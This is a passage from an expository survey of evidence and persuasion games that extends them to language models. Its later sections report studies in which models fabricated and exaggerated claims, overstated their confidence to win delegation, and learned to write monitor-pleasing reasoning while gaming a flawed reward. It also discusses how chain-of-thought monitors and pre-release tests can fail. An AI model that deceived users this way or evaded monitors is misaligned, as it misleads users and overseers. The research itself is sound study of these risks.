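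A dean who could commit to a salary rule might try to get professors to disclose bad news. To do this, he would have to pay more for bad news than for silence, although professors with bad news are worth less. He could use the extra information only to pay the wrong people more. In general, a sender hides evidence only to pass for someone of higher value, so the receiver could separate the two only by giving the larger reward to the one with the lower value.

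Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not draw adverse inferences when a defendant refuses to provide information. In the paper's model, the best rule to commit to includes such inferences, because it matches the equilibrium, in which silence counts as bad news. In the seller's game, a receiver who promised to treat silence as neutral would pay 1/2 for it, and her loss would rise from 0.037 to 0.052. If she promised to assume the worst, she would pay nothing for silence and every seller with proof would show it, but her loss would rise to 0.083 because a quarter of sellers have no proof. The model counts only the accuracy of the reward, so it leaves out other reasons for the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure to talk.

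### What the theorem requires

Hart and colleagues give a counterexample for each of their conditions, and the conditions fall into three groups.

The evidence must be nested. Every sender must be able to show everything he has, and Green and Laffont's condition must hold, which says that if one sender can pose as a second, and the second can pose as a third, then the first can also pose as the third. Suppose values of 0, 1 and 3 are equally likely, and a sender worth 3 cannot prove it and must pose as one of the others. The best rule pays 2 to anyone who looks like a 1 and nothing to anyone who looks like a 0. This is also an equilibrium without commitment, but in another equilibrium the sender worth 3 poses as a 0. The receiver then pays 1.5 to anyone who looks like a 0 and 1 to anyone who looks like a 1, and her average squared error rises from 0.67 to 1.5. So commitment can still help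 her by settling which equilibrium they play. The same is true of the listener with five facts, who gains from her rule only if the speaker knows it.

They also assume that a sender who gains nothing by hiding evidence shows all of it, and that the receiver takes unexpected evidence at face value. Without these assumptions, the dean might ignore a professor's good news because he suspects the professor is also hiding bad news, and professors would then have no reason to show him anything.

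For commitment to make no difference, all senders must also want the same thing. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of professor. One is worth 60 and has no evidence. The other can prove that he is worth 30, but would like a salary of 50, because a higher one brings duties he dislikes. If the dean sets salaries after hearing what professors reveal, nobody reveals anything and he pays everyone 45, which is wrong by 15 each time. If he commits to paying 70 for silence and 30 for bad news, the professor with bad news is no worse off revealing it, because both salaries are 20 away from the one he wants. The dean then overpays only the other professor, by 10. The dean has to commit, because once he hears nothing he knows the professor is worth 60 and would rather pay 60. Commitment also helps with the adviser. If his bias is 0.25 and the receiver promises to add 0.25 to whatever he reports,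 he tells the truth and her loss falls from 1/12 to 1/16.

Whatever the receiver believes, her payoff must also have a single peak, rising up to some best reward and falling after it. Suppose a foundation can give an applicant 0, 1 or 2 million dollars. Half of the applicants run small projects that need exactly 1 million, and can prove it. The foundation's payoff is 0 if it gives them 1 million, −2 if it gives them 2 million and −3 if it gives them nothing. The other half run large projects that need 2 million, and have no evidence. For these, its payoff is 3 if it gives them 2 million, 2 if it gives them nothing and 0 if it gives them 1 million.

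The foundation would like to promise 1 million to applicants who prove that their project is small and nothing to the others, which would earn it 1 on average. But when an applicant shows no proof, the foundation knows that the project is large and prefers to fund it fully. Applicants with small projects anticipate this and hide their evidence, so everyone gets 2 million and the foundation earns only 0.5. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and Determinism in a Game of Persuasion*, had earlier extended Glazer and Rubinstein's result to more than two actions for receivers with concave payoffs, a condition that excludes cases like this one.

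Commitment can also help when the sender is reluctant to hide evidence. In *Evidence Games*, a later paper with the same title, Osun and Ozbay study lying aversion in these games. Suppose that in the dean's original problem, hiding bad news bothers a professor as much as losing 15 in salary. Without commitment, he still hides it, since he earns 50 by staying silent and 30 by revealing it. But a dean who can commit will offer 55 for silence and 40 for bad news. The gap is now only 15, so the professor reveals the bad news, and the dean's average squared error falls from 150 to 37.5. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that only a reward can persuade a sender to reveal bad news, and this professor also dislikes hiding it.

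### Several applicants for one prize

In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) extend the result to problems with several senders, such as that of a dean with one job slot who must choose between departments, each of which knows the value of the person it would hire. They find that the receiver does as well without commitment and never needs to randomize, and that no sender needs to know anything about the others.

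Suppose the value of each department's hire is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Economics can prove its hire's value with probability 0.75, and history with probability 0.5. If a department offers no proof, the dean estimates its hire's value at 0.33 if it is economics and 0.41 if it is history. The estimate for history is higher because history is more likely to have no proof to show. She should favour history, giving it the slot unless economics proves a value above 0.41. If economics does, the slot should go to the department that proves the higher value.

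The dean would follow this rule even without committing to it, since it always gives the slot to the department with the higher estimate. Each department wants her estimate of its value to be as high as possible, whatever the other one does. So it makes no difference whether the departments present their cases in secret or one after the other.

The proof requires that each sender's information be independent of the others' and that each sender be able to present all of his evidence. The receiver's payoff must be a sum with one term for each sender, and a higher estimate of a sender's value must shift her choice in one direction. Some senders may want that shift and others may not, as when a manager assigns a task that only some employees want. The result does not cover the adviser, because his favourite action changes with the state. He therefore ranks the same two actions differently in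 different states and can be indifferent between them in some.

The result also depends on the senders holding the evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a dean who has no evidence but can pay to learn a department's true value. Her best allocation can be computed from the model with evidence by subtracting the cost of checking from each value, but they warn that the result on commitment does not carry over. Without commitment, the dean, like the judge who pays for her audits, would have no reason to check departments that always told the truth.

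### When both sides commit

In Bayesian persuasion, the prosecutor announces his reporting rule and the judge can only respond to it. Lin and colleagues argue that this gives the prosecutor two separate advantages, having the information and making the first proposal. When the two sides will meet many times, the judge can make proposals too.

Suppose the judge first announces that she will acquit everyone unless the prosecutor commits to reporting the truth. If he believes her, he tells the truth and wins 30 percent of cases instead of none, and every verdict is correct. Carrying out the threat would not make her worse off, because the reporting rule he would prefer leaves her no better off than acquitting everyone.

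Lin and colleagues treat the choice of a reporting rule and a decision rule as a bargain between sender and receiver, and call a successful bargain a joint commitment. Either side can refuse to deal, the sender by reporting nothing useful and the receiver by ignoring the report, so the result is babbling if they fail to agree. One standard way to predict the bargain is John Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. In the prosecutor's case, any sensible deal that wins him a share P of cases, from 0.3 to 0.6, gives the judge a share 1.3 − P of just verdicts. Their gains over babbling are P and 0.6 − P, and the product is largest when P is 0.3. Under the Nash solution, the prosecutor therefore reports the whole truth, and each side gains 0.3.

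In the adviser's game, both parties can do better by committing jointly than when she alone commits to the cap. He can promise to report θ exactly, and she can promise to add a little to his report. Under the Nash bargaining solution, she adds about 0.055, and the expected loss is 0.0031 for her and 0.0042 for him. But each would be tempted to break the promise, because he would like to inflate his reports and she would like to stop adding 0.055.

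Lin and colleagues tested their account by using language models, instructed to be rational and self-interested, to compute equilibria. They set up 87 versions of bargaining and persuasion problems, such as splitting coins, grading students and selling products, and ran each one 12 times. Theory already gave an answer for 62 of them. Of the five models, only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched these answers well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. The correlations for the other three were between 0.28 and 0.49.

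The long-term persuasion problems had no accepted solution. Lin and colleagues predicted that a sender who always proposes would take nearly all of the gains, while alternating proposals would lead to a fair split, as in ordinary bargaining. In the runs with o3, a player who always proposed earned 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. When the roles alternated, the player whose proposal was accepted earned 0.49 on average in persuasion and 0.40 in bargaining, where an equal split would give 0.33.

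Taking turns therefore weakened the proposer, as predicted, but the deals in persuasion were further from an equal split than those in bargaining. With 12 runs and a standard deviation of 0.17, the size of that difference is uncertain. The textbook problems may have been in the models' training data, so solving them is weak evidence that the models can solve a problem without a known answer. The experiments also assume that both sides will keep their agreements, so they test how players would divide the gains from a joint commitment, but not how a real sender and receiver would enforce one.

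## How do language models behave as senders in these games?

Lin and colleagues had language models work out how two imagined players would bargain. Other researchers make the model itself the sender: they tell it the state and the payoffs, then record the message it writes.

### A model as the biased adviser

Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave models the adviser's cheap-talk game. The prompt stated θ to six decimal places, the sender's bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one said that accuracy and honesty were important.

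Hasani Balyani and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four models that reason at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each model wrote one message for each of 200 values of θ under every combination of bias and prompt. Including follow-up tests, they collected 39,569 messages.

The researchers measured how much the messages revealed by fitting a statistical receiver to them, which learns the average θ behind each kind of message and chooses that as its action. The score is 1 if the messages reveal θ fully and 0 if they reveal nothing. The most informative equilibrium scores 0.53 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.18 at 0.12. The first four models scored 1.8 to 4.2 times as high as the equilibrium. They revealed a little less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still scored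 between 0.78 and 0.94. Asking the models to be honest or self-interested made almost no difference.

The models usually reported θ plus their bias, so a θ of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12 would give a report of 0.52. As in the adviser's game, this is not an equilibrium, because a sender who expected the receiver to subtract 0.12 would exaggerate more. A receiver who knows the habit chooses 0.40, and the sender loses 0.0144, the same as if it had reported θ truthfully and been believed. The sender would get its preferred choice only if the receiver believed the report of 0.52. The prompts did not specify how the receiver would interpret the message, so the models may have assumed she would take it at face value.

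*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites several experiments in which human senders also revealed more than the equilibrium predicts, even when they played only once.

The scoring also favours openness, because Hasani Balyani and colleagues fit the receiver to the messages afterwards, so she always knows the sender's reporting rule. This puts the sender in the position of an adviser with full commitment, whose best rule is to reveal everything. Using the equilibrium partition instead would have raised the sender's loss from 0.0144 to 0.0496. They conclude that the test does not show that models are honest or that they cannot strategise, and that it does not show what models would do if vagueness benefited them. Vagueness would benefit a model in the prosecutor's position.

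### Telling the models how many intervals to use

In a follow-up test, the prompt told the sender how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The table shows how often each model then named the interval containing θ from the correct partition. In a control test, the prompt overstated the number of intervals by two.

| Model | Correct interval, told the right number | Correct interval, told a number too high by two |
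|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four older models | 0% | 0% |

At a bias of 0.12, for example, the control prompt asked for four intervals, although no equilibrium has more than two. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the instruction and used the correct two. GPT-5.5 used the wrong number it was given and often wrote only a label such as "Interval 9". It may have worked out the partition in the first test, or it may produce some partition for any number in the prompt. The formula for the intervals is standard and very likely in the training data, so even a correct answer may come from memory.

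None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium partition without the hint, although they correctly stated both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 comprehension checks. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because a sender always does better against the fitted receiver by revealing more.

### An error in reading the messages

The choice of receiver nearly reversed the findings. Sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, do not preserve the size of a figure such as 0.0592, so a receiver that relied on them alone made almost full revelation look like near-babbling. The receiver that Hasani Balyani and colleagues preregistered avoided this by extracting the number from the message, and used embeddings only when the message had no number.

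That receiver misread the messages in the follow-up test, where models named intervals, so it misclassified the models and hid the gap between the reasoning models and the rest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error by checking directly, without a fitted receiver, whether the text of each message stated a correct interval. They then built a receiver that could read intervals, and its results agreed with the direct check. At a bias of 0.01, the four reasoning models now scored between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the equilibrium's 0.53.

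Their method for counting intervals was also wrong. It added a penalty of 5.3 for each extra interval, but extra intervals could reduce the total error by only about 17. It therefore reported two intervals even for a sender that followed a seven-interval partition perfectly. They fixed this by scaling the error to the noise in the data.

### Claims that a receiver can partly check

An employer can check an applicant's degree but not how well he works with others. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game that mixes checkable and uncheckable claims. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver can check half of them. The sender may leave out any fact, and each one it states slightly lowers its payoff. Its payoff is higher when the receiver is accurate about some facts and overestimates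 others.

The receiver has a limit of two to four checks in the small game and three to eight in the large one, and each check lowers her payoff. She then estimates every fact. The sender receives a penalty if a conclusive check contradicts one of its claims.

Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 games per pairing at each game size. Mahmud and colleagues use "fabrication" for a false claim about a checkable fact and "exaggeration" for a false claim about an uncheckable one. The table gives the results for the small game, with each fact weighted by importance.

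| Model | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spending on checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
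| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Four of the five models made false claims about checkable facts despite the penalty. GPT-4.1 mini made none but left out about half of what mattered. Kimi earned the most as a sender in the small game. In the large game, receivers caught its fabrications more often, and Grok earned more. Every sender in that game left out at least half of the facts, by weight.

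As receivers, the models were about equally accurate and differed mainly in how much they spent on checks, with GPT-4.1 mini spending more than its accuracy was worth. When Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a summary of how the best receivers had used their checks, it spent 19 percent less in the large game without becoming less accurate.

Receivers treated silence as at most mildly bad news. In the small game, they estimated omitted facts at only slightly below their prior average. In the large one, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini estimated them at almost exactly the average. Some trust is reasonable here, since a sender may stay silent to avoid the cost of a claim.

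Mahmud and colleagues also changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and claim costs, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared and Grok left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver was most accurate in this version and least accurate without checks. These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but they come from a single pair of models.

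They also conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Five models are too few to establish this, and the results in the table are mixed, with GPT-5 mini doing well in both roles.

### Reports about the sender's own ability

In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), the sender is an AI agent that reports how likely it is to complete a task. Its chance is 85 percent if the task is easy and 15 percent if it is hard, and only the agent knows which. The user can pay 0.10 to delegate the task or spend effort worth 0.50 doing it herself. A completed task is worth 1 to her, so she delegates if she thinks the agent's chance of success is at least 60 percent. The game has two rounds. The agent earns the fee whenever she delegates, and she learns whether it succeeds only if she delegates. She does not know how honest or able it is.

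Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck for a failure that followed a confident report, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation.

They gave the agent's role to one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, told it its true chance of success, and asked it to maximise its fees. The prompt described it as a "strategic" agent whose reports need not be true. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks and 98 percent of easy ones. Where the only equilibrium is to claim high confidence every time, it made that claim on 72 percent of hard tasks. Its stated forecasts help to explain the shortfall. When the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model put the probability of delegation at 68 percent on average.

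Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tasks are easy and the agent reports in this way. It claims high confidence on about 490 easy tasks and 280 hard ones, and would succeed on just under 60 percent of these. A user who understood the agent's habits would therefore do every task herself. If an adviser added 0.12 to every report, she could subtract it, but this agent has only two possible reports, so she cannot tell which of its high-confidence claims are exaggerated.

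Arghal and colleagues average the user's loss over many possible beliefs about the agent, including beliefs that it is probably honest. A user who took every report at face value would lose 68 percent of the gain she would get from an honest agent. If she understood how strategic agents report, she could recover only 29 percent of that loss.

In a more realistic test, the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and gave its confidence as a number, once outside the game and once inside it. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.10 outside the game and by 0.19 inside it. Of the answers it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 87 percent were correct outside the game and 74 percent inside it.

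The size of these effects depends on the prompt. Arghal and colleagues tried six versions and report rates for five, in which the model claimed high confidence on 56 to 86 percent of hard tasks. Their main results come from the version with the lowest rate. They discarded the rate from the sixth version, which described the payoffs but not the user's aims, because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent always reports the opposite of the truth.

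### Training a model to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a model for persuading another model. The first model, the sender, argues for a claim taken from an online debate or a similar collection. The second, the receiver, gives its opinion on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The sender's gain is the number of points the receiver moves towards the claim.

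They first tested seven existing models on 475 claims, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, 0.23 points after one message and 1.27 after three rounds. After three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04 and GPT-4o gained 0.62. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Its gain after three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 against the receiver it trained with. Its gain also rose against two receivers not used in its training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B.

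The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. Even the untrained small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

Cheng and You describe their game as Bayesian persuasion, but their sender learns the state before it writes, and nothing binds it to a reporting rule. The sender's gains also seem too large for a rational receiver. If the seven opinions stood for evenly spaced beliefs and the receiver's prior was accurate, even a sender with full commitment would gain less than one point on average. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27, which suggests that the receiver was too trusting or started from mistaken beliefs. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 of the conversations, and they generally found the receiving model's changes of opinion reasonable, but the sender was not trying to persuade the reviewers themselves.

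### Payoffs in a prompt

Except for the trained model, the senders in these tests had only the payoffs that a prompt described. A model may treat such payoffs as an arithmetic problem, a role to play, or a detail to ignore. The tests can therefore show whether a model can find a strategy and how it responds to a described incentive, but not which incentives it acquired in training or whether it would act on them when nobody mentions a game. Cheng and You's training comes closer to a real incentive, but they trained one small model on one kind of task.

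The messages were also much simpler than most reports. In the cheap-talk and confidence games, they were usually a number, an interval or a choice between two levels of confidence. A long report can also mislead through emphasis and order, which these games do not measure. The receivers were formulas or other models rather than people.

Most of these papers are preprints, so their results may change. Hasani Balyani and colleagues revised their conclusions after finding the errors in their method. They published their code and all their messages, so others can check the new figures.

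The tested models are also becoming outdated. Cheng and You tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and MixTalk and the confidence game used models from 2025. Only the cheap-talk benchmark includes models from 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already released even newer ones. Age matters in the cheap-talk benchmark, where GPT-4o never named a correct interval and Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly always did.

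## Which of these cases describes an AI whose reporting process cannot be audited?

The receiver in the cheap-talk benchmark always knew the sender's reporting rule, but a manager who reads an AI system's review of a contract sees the report without seeing how the system produced it. How much she should believe the report depends on which of the three promises in a commitment the system keeps.

### Fixed weights and the three promises

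Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same until the developer releases a new version. Together with the prompt, they give a probability for every possible output. This is a reporting rule that exists before the system sees the case, and the system follows it because every output comes from those probabilities.

Commitment takes more than a fixed rule, since even a prosecutor who calls everyone guilty follows one. A rule changes what the receiver can learn only if she knows it, and she doesn't know the AI system's rule. Even if the developer publishes the weights, she still doesn't know how often the system would call an innocent defendant guilty. The rule may also change without her noticing, because the company that runs the service can rewrite the prompt or switch to another version.

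### A commitment that others cannot see

Economists studied this problem in a market where one firm chooses its output before another. If the second firm sees the choice, the first gains by producing a lot, because the second then produces less. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that this advantage disappears if the second firm sees the choice with even slight noise. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) restates his conditions, which are that there are finitely many outputs and signals, every output can produce the same set of signals, and neither firm randomizes.

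Suppose the prosecutor chooses between an honest rule and one that calls everyone guilty. An inspector tells the judge which rule he chose, but is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is sure he chose the honest rule, she will treat any report to the contrary as an error and convict anyway, so he does better by calling everyone guilty. If neither of them randomizes, the only equilibrium outcome is that he calls everyone guilty and she acquits everyone, although the inspector is almost always right.

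Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ruling out randomization. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome, and they give a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. In the prosecutor's version, he chooses the dishonest rule 0.8 percent of the time. After a "guilty" report, the judge always convicts if the inspection result was good and convicts 29 percent of the time if it was bad. The prosecutor wins 29.8 percent of cases, almost the 30 percent he would win with perfect inspection. If the inspector is wrong 10 percent of the time, he wins 27.6 percent. Above an error rate of 3/13 (about 23 percent), he wins no cases in any equilibrium.

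Laboratory evidence favours the reply to Bagwell. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like his, each with a different signal quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players.

Observation may also cost something. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the first mover gives the same payoffs as if nobody could observe him. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, reached a more hopeful result, finding a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in a contest where the second mover pays for a more or less precise signal. Users of AI systems face a similar cost, because reading test results takes time and a user who already trusts a system has little reason to spend it.

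People can also learn a rule from a sample of its results. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the ideal commitment may then work badly, and that in some games moving first gives no advantage. Suppose a judge has seen how the prosecutor reported 100 innocent defendants, and trusts him if he called at most 42 of them guilty. The prosecutor's ideal rule calls 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty, so he would pass only about 47 percent of the time and win 28 percent of cases. If he calls a third of them guilty instead, he passes about 97 percent of the time and wins 52 percent. Testing by sample pushes a committed sender towards honesty because he needs a margin in case the sample is unlucky.

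### Cheap talk or persuasion

Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their benchmark because AI advisers speak after seeing the input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. The lack of verification is the deciding reason, since a committed sender may also see the state before sending a message. Such verification is missing at present, but that could change.

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) assume that the AI commits to a reporting rule and the human knows it, which is the opposite of a reporting process that cannot be audited. This lets them isolate how conflicting incentives affect the information the human receives. The state is a string of n bits, which could record whether each of ten complaints against a supplier is justified. The human earns a point for each bit she guesses correctly, and the AI earns a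 point for each bit she guesses is 1. This is the prosecutor's problem with n defendants in a single report.

Let R₀ be the number of bits she would expect to get right with no report. They prove that, when the AI uses a rule that is best for itself, she gets at most (n + R₀)/2 right. Since she can always get half of them right by guessing, this is never more than 3/2 of R₀. The proof has three steps:

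- On any bit, her point and the AI's point add up to at most 2 if the bit is 1, and at most 1 if it is 0. In total, they cannot exceed n plus the expected number of 1s.
- The AI can guarantee itself a certain score. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows her both strings without saying which is real. She thinks them equally likely, so she guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, she guesses 1 with probability 2p − p².
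- The AI's best rule earns at least this much, and what remains of the total is the most she can get.

If each of the ten complaints is justified with probability 0.3, she gets 7 right with no report, and an honest report would raise this to 10. The general formula caps her at 8.5, and the three steps give a tighter cap of 7.9 with these numbers. If the complaints are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can apply the prosecutor's rule to each one. She gains only when the complaints are linked in a way that stops the AI from pooling all of them as it would like. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example in which she does 39/31, or about 1.26, times as well as with no report. The largest possible ratio is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

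These are limits on how much a misaligned AI can help. In the model, the human also never does worse than with no report, but only because she knows the rule. A judge who overestimated the prosecutor's credibility reached fewer just verdicts than if she had ignored him. A user who overestimates an AI system's credibility can likewise do worse than if she had ignored it.

### Claims that users can partly check

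Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, places ordinary conversation with a chatbot close to cheap talk, because a system can sound fluent and confident without having done good work. Users can move it towards verifiable disclosure by demanding sources, records of where information came from, or repeated checks by other systems. Hila ranks cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion from least to most trustworthy. The prosecutor example contradicts the order of the last two, since the judge reaches the just verdict every time when the prosecutor has proof, but only 70 percent of the time when the prosecutor has full commitment.

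Even reliable disclosure may not lead people to good decisions. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Six groups differed in the share of poor systems (low, medium or high) and in whether they saw each system's accuracy. A seventh group had a high share of poor systems and saw both accuracy and a data-quality score, which indicated how well each system would generalise.

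With no information, participants used the systems too little when poor ones were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing only the systems' accuracy helped participants avoid poor ones, enough to offset a doubling of the share of poor systems, but did not change how often they delegated. Participants with full information avoided the poor systems, but delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. As a result, they did about 20 percent worse than if they had always delegated.

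The experimenters decided what to disclose, so the study does not test whether sellers would reveal bad news. Erlei and colleagues designed the accuracy-only condition to resemble a market in which sellers advertise good benchmark scores and say little about weaknesses. An accuracy score describes a system's reports on average, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular report is wrong.

### A hidden rule and a trusted test

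The model in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* comes closest to describing an AI system that someone tests before release. It adds two assumptions to the override model. The receiver knows which rules are possible but not which one is installed, and before deployment a trusted certifier publishes a sample of recommendations alongside the true states.

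The judge can learn only the mixture of installed rule and free choice, but that is all she needs. Suppose one prosecutor always follows a rule that calls 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty. A second follows a rule that calls 2/7 of them guilty, but 20 percent of the time he overrides it and calls the defendant guilty regardless. A third has a fully honest rule and overrides it in the same way 3/7 of the time. All three call 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty, so their samples look alike and the judge should treat them alike.

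A public test then checks whether the sample justifies following the recommendations. If it does, the paper proves that following them is an equilibrium in the next case. If it doesn't, the receiver decides without a report. If the list of possible rules is finite and the margin is large enough, the test will usually give the right result on a large sample. These prosecutors leave no margin, since their "guilty" reports are right exactly half the time.

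The proof assumes that the sender cannot influence the sample and that the same rule operates afterwards. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test would break the assumptions, and so would updating the system after the test. The paper also takes the installed rule as given, so it doesn't explain why a developer would choose a good one.

### An AI that cannot promise silence

Lack of commitment can do harm even when the AI wants what its user wants. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who chooses a major attack, a minor attack or none. The AI knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly.

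| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Each cell lists the defender's payoff first. Without the AI, the attacker does best with a minor attack, giving the defender 2. With the AI, a strong defender's strength is always revealed, because proof of it stops the attack. The attacker then reads silence as weakness and launches a major attack, so the defender's average payoff falls to −3.5. This is unraveling, and it hurts the party the AI is trying to help. Mattsson and colleagues note that committing in advance to say nothing would restore the payoff of 2. In another of their examples, the AI speaks to the defender in private, but its presence still lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2 because the attacker plans for a better-informed opponent.

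The attacker may hold back even if he is not certain of the AI's rule. Suppose he thinks there is a probability s that the AI is built never to disclose. After silence, he thinks the defender is weak with probability 1/(1 + s), and a major attack is his best choice only if that probability is above 3/4. So he holds back if s is at least 1/3.

### Do visible chains of thought open the process to audit?

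Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were a faithful record, it would give the reader more than a commitment does. A judge who knows the reporting rule knows that half of the "guilty" reports are false, but a faithful record would show her which ones. It would work like proof, or like a lie detector if it exposed only some false reports.

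Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a visible record may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and that even when it does, a monitor may fail to use it. They tested for both problems in open-weight models. In the first study, models looked for security flaws in code. In one model's internal activity, they found a pattern that matched a step in its written reasoning. Removing this pattern changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is some evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the answers.

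A jury of three other models judged the work inaccurately, although it saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer. For that model, the jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, below the 0.53 it would have scored by always giving the most common label. Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The incorrect analyses were mistakes, not deliberate lies, but an auditor who caught so few false reports would be far below the 4/7 detection rate at which the judge starts to benefit from checking.

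In the second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. A rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. Li and colleagues worked with internal activity and raw reasoning, but users may see only the provider's summary, which can leave out hesitations and corrections.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that a model's reasoning must carry information about its output to help a monitor, but that this condition is not sufficient. For example, the reasoning may predict the wording of an answer and still reveal nothing about the property the monitor is looking for.

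They also trained a model on mathematics problems with a deliberately flawed reward that gave full credit to any negative answer. Training also rewarded the model when its reasoning satisfied a monitor. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning while still giving negative answers. An extra reward for reasoning that predicts the output reduced this cheating. In other experiments, reasoning could become uninformative even when training put no pressure on it. So the reasoning is one more message from the sender, and it is evidence about the process only to the extent that training has not shaped it to look good.

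### The AI and its developer

The sender in these models could be the AI or the company that built it. Hila argues that when an AI system departs from what its user wants, the behavior is better understood as a disposition that comes from its data and training than as an intention. Developers, by contrast, have a clear interest in more usage, and Hila describes their training choices as a quasi-commitment to that goal.

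If the developer is the sender, it chooses the reporting rule through training and never sees the individual case. Fixed weights then resemble a real commitment, and the main difficulty is that users can't observe it well, as in Bagwell's game. If training has instead left the AI with aims that it pursues case by case, the AI is the sender and its weights store a cheap-talk strategy, so keeping them fixed doesn't create a useful commitment.

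The developer may also fail to install the rule it wants. A developer who rewarded honest reasoning, as in the experiment by Anwar and colleagues, could end up with a system that only looked honest, and would then announce the wrong rule in good faith. The developer is also an interested party. Users therefore have to judge its claims about the system as well as the system's claims about the case.

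### Which facts change the case

The table takes a system with the prosecutor's preferences and shows how its position changes with the facts of its deployment.

| Fact about the deployment | Closest case | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can test the system or learn how its cases turned out | Cheap talk | 0 | 0.7 |
| Readers see only how often it gives each answer | Known frequencies | 0.6 | 0.7 |
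| Outsiders know the rule of the exact version in use, and nobody can change it | Full commitment | 0.6 | 0.7 |
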